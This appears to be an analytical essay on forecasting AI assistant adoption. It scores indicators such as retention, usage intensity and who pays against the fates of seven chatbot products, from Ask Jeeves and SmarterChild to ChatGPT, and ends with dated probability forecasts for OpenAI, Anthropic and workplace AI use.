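The question about work hours is much better designed than Gartner's predictions. According to the wording in Manifold's forecasting-market version, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, the answer will come from a future edition of the St. Louis Fed's study or a similar one that an expert panel selects. The median forecasts were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030.

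The experts' forecast for 2025 was probably too low. The St. Louis Fed's estimate of AI's share of work hours was already 4.1% around autumn 2024, and it was 6.3% in spring 2026. Linear interpolation gives about 5.6% for autumn 2025. The experts had in effect predicted no growth over a year in which the share probably rose by more than a third.

For the later dates, the result depends on which curve is used. Between autumn 2024 and spring 2026, the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a year, and its log-odds rose by about 0.30 a year.

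| | Experts' median | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | 8% | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| Late 2030 | 18% | 13% | 21% |

The experts' forecast for 2027 now looks slightly low. Their forecast of 18% for 2030 requires growth to speed up, but by less than a logistic curve implies. Two measurements are too few to tell which curve is right. The logistic figures also rest on the assumption that AI could eventually assist with every hour of work. Some of those hours are spent driving trucks or cleaning hospital wards, so the true ceiling must be lower unless AI spreads well beyond office tasks.

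Despite the panel's good design, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its account of one result after critics pointed out that the question had asked panelists to predict other people's judgements, according to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The panel's long-range questions will take years to resolve, but researchers can watch how opinions change in the meantime. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the panel updated its answers to a 2025 question for the first time.

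Forecasts of what AI can do have had more time to resolve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. OpenAI's forecast of when it would reach a billion users was also too early.

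Todd's scores don't necessarily apply to adoption, because a forecaster could have predicted the models' progress correctly but misjudged how much people would use them. Models improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, yet the share of working time the average user saved stayed just under 6%.

Employers and employees have also made conflicting forecasts. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Both forecasts can be checked around early 2029, but a 1% change in a firm's workforce could have many causes, so headcount alone won't show which group was right.

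## Which indicators separated lasting products from passing ones

Many of the failed forecasts relied on sign-ups, stated plans or an early growth curve. To test whether other indicators would have done better, a forecaster can use only the information available to outsiders roughly two years after each product's launch.

### Seven products at about two years old

In the table, "gap" means no figure was public. Klarna's assistant represents customer-service bots because it has the fullest record. A few entries date from some months before or after the two-year mark.

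| Indicator | Ask Jeeves, 1999 | SmarterChild, 2002–03 | Alexa, early 2017 | Messenger bots, early 2018 | Character.AI, late 2024 | ChatGPT, late 2024 | Klarna's assistant, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups or users | 1.9 million a month | 8 million names, 1 million a week | 6.5 million smart speakers of all brands shipped in 2016 | 200,000 bots, users a gap | About 20 million a month | Almost 350 million a week | Two-thirds of service chats |
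| Intensity per user | 16 questions a month | 4.5 messages a day | Gap | Gap | Over an hour a day | About 3 messages a day | Not relevant |
| Retention | Gap | Gap | 3% for skills, gap for Alexa | Gap for the platform | Gap | Gap | Not relevant |
| Task success | Failed 3 of 3 test questions | Gap | Gap | 30% of requests without human help | Gap | Gap | Repeat inquiries down 25% |
| Task value against the alternative | Easier than keywords for common questions | Same facts free in a browser | Handy when hands are busy | Web page often quicker | Company at any hour | Saved users about 6% of their working hours | 2 minutes instead of 11 |
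| Who pays | Advertisers | Almost nobody | Amazon | Businesses | Under 1% of users | Some users, businesses, investors | Klarna |
| Cost to serve | Below the site's revenue | Low per reply, plus monitoring | Gap | Low per bot | Gap | Gap | Below the savings |
| Legal exposure | Gap | Children among users | Gap | Gap | Lawsuit over a child's death | Copyright lawsuits | Gap |

ChatGPT's message rate is a billion prompts a day divided by almost 350 million weekly users. Sam Altman gave the prompt figure in December 2024, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*.

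SmarterChild itself earned nothing in 2002, although advertisers such as eBay and Ford were hiring ActiveBuddy to make bots for them, as *IM Marketing Picks up Steam* (2002) reported. When ActiveBuddy decided to charge $10 a year for SmarterChild, Techdirt's *Would You Pay To IM A Bot?* (2003) asked why anyone would message a program for a sports score that a browser could find as quickly. The writer had never used SmarterChild and overlooked the banter that most people came for, but was right that hardly anyone would pay. Comparing the product with the best alternative predicted revenue better than counting its eight million screen names.

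The retention row is almost empty. At two years, none of the six products that people chose to use had a public retention figure for the whole product. The companies could have calculated one from their logs, but outsiders had to guess.

The next table gives the four outcomes. The last column asks whether outside developers built things that people kept using.

| Product | Still running? | Lasting habit? | Revenue covers costs? | Developers found users? |
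|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Jeeves | Until 2026 | Yes, but mostly at Google | From 2003 | Not a platform |
| SmarterChild | Left AOL in 2002, sold in 2006 | Cut short | No | No |
| Alexa | Yes | Yes | Not by 2021 | Rarely |
| Messenger bots | Mostly as menus and buttons | No | Unknown | Rarely |
| Character.AI | Sold in bankruptcy | Yes | No | Not a platform |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Unclear |
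| Klarna's assistant | Yes | Customers can't choose | Saves money | Not a platform |

### How each indicator did

These scores are judgements about how well each indicator pointed to each outcome.

| Indicator | Survival | Habit | Revenue | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | Poor | Poor | Poor | Attracted them, but not their users |
| Intensity | Poor | Fair | Misleading | Untested |
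| Retention | Fair | Good, if public | Poor | Good |
| Task success | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Task value | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Who pays | Good | Poor | Good | Untested |
| Cost to serve | Fair | Poor | Good, alongside who pays | Untested |
| Legal exposure | One case | Poor | One case | Untested |

Almost every product had many sign-ups, including those that faded. Heavy use was some evidence that people had formed a habit, but it was a misleading guide to whether a product could cover its costs. SmarterChild and Character.AI had some of the heaviest use, and neither could pay for itself.

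Task success mattered less than one might expect. Ask Jeeves grew for years even though it failed on easy questions, and a support bot can save money even if it fails most of the time. A low success rate did more damage to bots on Messenger, where customers could open a web page instead.

Who paid for a chatbot was the best indicator of both its survival and its revenue. Klarna pays for a bot that lowers its own costs, and Alexa survived because Amazon could afford the losses. But a rich owner does not guarantee survival. Facebook closed its assistant M even though it could easily have afforded to keep it. M relied on human trainers, so the cost of serving users was a clear warning.

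Cost figures can also leave out relevant spending. In early 1999, Ask Jeeves's public site earned enough to cover its content costs, but not the company's spending on sales and marketing. If a product needs constant advertising to keep its audience, that advertising is part of the cost of serving them.

Legal exposure gave a correct warning about Character.AI, and nothing can be said about how often it would give a false one.

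### SmarterChild's users wrote as much as ChatGPT's

Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, which works out to about 3.7 a day per user. SmarterChild's million weekly users sent about 4.5 a day each in 2002, based on figures its chief executive gave InternetNews. A forecaster ranking the two by messages per user would have put SmarterChild more than a fifth ahead.

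The order of the two is uncertain. SmarterChild's figures were both minimums, "over one million" users and "much more than" 4.5 million messages. If it had 1.3 million users, 4.5 million messages would be about 3.5 per user. If it had one million users but the company also counted the bot's replies, each person sent only about 2.3. BGR's *25 Years Ago, AOL Launched An AI Chatbot Long Before ChatGPT* repeats the larger totals that circulated later, which work out to about 2 messages per user a day.

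ChatGPT's rate is uncertain too. TechRadar paired 2.5 billion prompts a day with "more than 500 million" weekly users, which gives 5 prompts per user per day and puts ChatGPT ahead. The user count was probably a few months old, and with 700 million users the rate is 3.6. OpenAI also counts accounts and browser cookies, not people, which drew new attention in December 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. If accounts outnumbered people by 20%, each person was sending about 4.4 messages a day. SmarterChild's users could also have several screen names.

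Still, every version puts both products at a few messages a day, and their fates could hardly have been more different.

A SmarterChild message might be an insult or a menu choice, whereas a ChatGPT message might contain a long document. Chatterji and colleagues classified each ChatGPT message using only its first 5,000 characters.

ChatGPT and SmarterChild differed more in what people used them for than in how many messages each user sent. About 77% of ChatGPT's messages, or about 2.8 per user per day, were for practical guidance, information or writing. ActiveBuddy found that 97% of SmarterChild's users were chatting for fun. If 97% of its messages were also for fun, each user sent only about 0.14 a day for any other purpose, a twentieth of ChatGPT's rate. That estimate is crude because the 97% is a share of users, not messages, and its date is unknown. Some people also value chatting for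 fun enough to pay for it, as Character.AI's subscribers do.

### Retention of what?

In early 2017, the only public retention figure for Alexa was 3%, and it covered skills rather than the speaker itself. A forecaster who applied it to the speaker would have expected people to abandon the device, but they kept using it for a decade. Alexa's own second-week retention was at least 75%, a figure that leaked only in 2021.

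Phone apps give a sense of how far apart those figures are. *Sovereignty of the Apps* (2016) found that fewer than 30% of users were still using a typical app after seven days. The 100 most popular apps kept more than half. Among apps with at least 1,000 users, only 3% kept three-quarters, a share Alexa retained even in a weak year. The comparison is loose because the study used a generous measure, counting people as retained until the last time they opened the app, and because a speaker that someone has paid for stays in the home.

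The same mistake is possible with current products. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that OpenAI's own staff now use its agent, Codex, for nearly all the business tasks they once gave ChatGPT. Those employees would count as lost users in a retention figure for ChatGPT at work, although they rely on OpenAI's models more than before. Codex's active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so many other people may be making the same switch.

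Retention predicts survival less well than people often assume, even when it is measured on the right product. In *The Lifecycles of Apps in a Social Ecosystem*, Kloumann, Adamic and colleagues (2015) studied the 2,319 most popular apps that people logged into with a Facebook account and tried to predict which would keep more than half of their active users from June 2013 to June 2014. About half did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

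| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Friends who also used the app | 60% |
| Retention of new users | 61% |
| Users' age, country and Facebook activity | 66% |
| Trend in user numbers over the past year | 71% |
| Everything together | 73% |

Retention of new users beat guessing by only 11 points, while the past year's trend in user numbers beat it by 21. The trend probably did better partly because it already reflects retention. A product can maintain its user numbers for a year only if people come back or newcomers replace those who leave, and the trend captures both.

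High usage even in an app's slowest week was one of the signs that it would last. Companies publish record highs, which a publicity campaign can produce. Forecasters would learn more from the figure for the lowest week of the past year, which a company could publish without revealing much about its business.

These results may understate how useful retention is as an indicator for new products. Every app in the sample was already popular, so apps that lost nearly all their users in the first month had mostly dropped out before the test began. The prediction also covered only one year, and probably few of the apps resembled chatbots.

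### Are the old products a fair comparison?

*Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) describes a trade-off in choosing a reference class. The past cases should resemble the new one, but requiring a closer resemblance leaves fewer of them. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says the choice is harder when a project involves new technology.

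The objection to applying the old cases to current assistants is serious. SmarterChild and the original Alexa relied on replies that people had prepared, so each new subject required more work, whereas a better language model can improve answers on thousands of subjects at once. On this view, Alexa's owners kept to music and timers because the software could do little else, and its history is no guide to how people will use a product that can do more every few months.

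The behavior of ChatGPT's first users supports the objection, since their use declined and then recovered as OpenAI improved the product. No older chatbot is known to have won back its early users this way.

Newer evidence from businesses is weaker. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examined how companies used three generations of models released between April and September. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that requests to the most capable models rose 3.5-fold per active user between April and November, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. Most of the increase therefore came from people choosing a stronger model for requests they might have made anyway.

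OpenAI's researchers also compared 19 types of department, such as engineering and sales. Use of the strongest models tended to grow faster in departments where one of the new models had improved most on a test of professional tasks. The correlation was 0.34, so the improvement accounts for about 12% of the variation in growth (0.34 squared). With only 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the true correlation could be zero. Better models probably increase use, but forecasters can't yet say by how much.

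The objection is also weaker for cost, payment and liability. A model can become much more useful while free users still pay nothing, and a grieving family can sue a chatbot's maker however good the chatbot is. Character.AI went bankrupt even though open models were improving, computing costs were falling and its revenue was growing.

Those three indicators are not wholly separate from quality, though. Progress in AI lowers the cost to serve, because a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Quality also affects payment, since OpenAI insiders blamed its stalled revenue partly on a disappointing model. But payment depends mostly on being better than the alternatives. If ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all improve by the same amount, users gain a great deal, but no company gains much power to raise its price.

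Forecasters should therefore keep only some lessons from the old products. Alexa's history is poor evidence that people will only ever use assistants for a few simple tasks. It is much better evidence that a popular free or cheap product can lose money for years, because Alexa's losses depended more on Amazon's business plan than on how well Alexa understood speech.

### What seven cases can't settle

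Reference-class forecasting normally uses far more data. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says the method needs enough past projects for statistically meaningful conclusions. In *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024), the reference class for Amazon's sales growth had 1,073 members. Only about one in five of them had grown as fast as the most optimistic of 43 experts expected Amazon to grow. The expert could still be right, but Amazon would have to be unusual to meet that forecast.

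Three of the seven chatbot products clearly became lasting habits for their users: Alexa, Character.AI and ChatGPT. Even if the seven were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 10% to 82%. With the same share among 1,073 cases, the interval would be 40% to 46%.

With so few cases, useless indicators can look good by luck. Suppose eight indicators point up or down at random for seven products, and a forecaster compares each indicator with four outcomes. If the 32 comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one matches all seven products is 22%, and the chance that at least one matches six or more is 87%. The scores above are believable mainly where a mechanism supports them, such as the link between having a payer and having revenue.

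The seven were also not a random sample, since all are famous. Kloumann and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing apps by their popularity at the start of the year, before anyone knew which would last. Someone could do the same for chatbots by listing the 200 most used today and checking which are still in use in December 2028.

Most of the user counts come from the companies themselves, and some of the most useful figures became public only through leaks or a bankruptcy court. Several indicators are also correlated. People return to products that help them, so retention and task value are partly the same evidence, and a forecaster who treats them as independent will be too confident.

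### Forecasts for current assistants

The indicators support different conclusions about whether people will use assistants habitually, how much money assistants will earn and how any one company will fare. The probabilities below are judgements, and each forecast has a measure and a date so that readers can score it.

| Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|
| More than 39.2% of American workers use generative AI for work in a given week in spring 2028 (Real-Time Population Survey) | 95% |
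| Anthropic reports an operating profit for 2027 | 55% |
| OpenAI reports an operating profit for 2028 | 15% |
| ChatGPT has the largest share of the chatbot app market in January 2028 (Apptopia) | 55% |
| OpenAI, or a company that has bought it, still runs ChatGPT or a direct successor at the end of 2028 | 95% |

The habit of using AI assistants looks secure, because weekly use at work grew by 11 percentage points in about a year and a half and ChatGPT's growth rules out heavy permanent losses of users. The tasks they do are of modest value to most people, but so were Alexa's timers, and AI assistants are useful for many more things. At the same pace, weekly use at work would reach about 54% in another two years. A central forecast of 50% allows for some slowing, since many jobs still offer little for an assistant to do.

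That forecast would most likely fail because of a change in what counts as use. Agents might take over tasks without a worker asking them to, or AI might become so ordinary in other software that people stop mentioning it in surveys.

Revenue is less certain, though more people are paying. OpenAI said in December 2026 that 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were paying subscribers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026). That is 8.3%, up from just over 5% early in the year. At $20 a month each, those subscribers would bring in $24 billion a year, nearly half of OpenAI's annual revenue run rate of $50 billion. The true figure is probably lower because OpenAI also sells a cheaper plan.

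OpenAI has stopped treating the size of its audience as the main sign of success. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told staff on 3 December that revenue now came first and that measures such as weekly users "require a second step to turn into revenue". If staff follow that instruction, user growth may slow because OpenAI is putting less effort into it, so forecasters should not take the slowdown as proof that demand is weakening.

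OpenAI's own revenue forecasts have been too high. In October, it expected a year-end run rate of $70 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026). Reaching that from $50 billion at the end of November would require 40% growth in a month.

OpenAI is unlikely to make a profit in 2028 because its costs are too high. Its operating costs per dollar of revenue have fallen by about 20% since 2025, but are still roughly $2.08. If they keep falling by a fifth each year, revenue will not cover them until about 2030. OpenAI could break even sooner by spending less on training, but it would risk falling behind its rivals. Anthropic is already close to breaking even. Its main uncertainty is whether demand will grow fast enough to use all the computing it has agreed to buy.

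Legal exposure is a smaller threat to these companies than it was to Character.AI. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one user in a million is seriously harmed, and that this happens every year at $10 million per case. Character.AI, with 12 million monthly users, would lose $120 million a year, or nearly two years of revenue at its August 2026 rate. OpenAI would lose $12 billion, or about three months of revenue. The rate of harm and the cost per case are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on them, because OpenAI earns about eight times as much per user. Its actual advantage is somewhat smaller, since OpenAI counts users by the week and Character.AI by the month.

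The forecast for ChatGPT's market position is the least certain. ChatGPT's share of the app market fell by 24 percentage points in the year to early 2026, while Gemini's rose by about 10. If both trends had continued, Gemini would have overtaken ChatGPT by the autumn. ChatGPT's large gain in users around September suggests that they did not. But PYMNTS reported that Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July, and Google can promote it to everyone who uses its search engine. Ask Jeeves's audience was also still growing in 2001, when Google had already become its main competitor.
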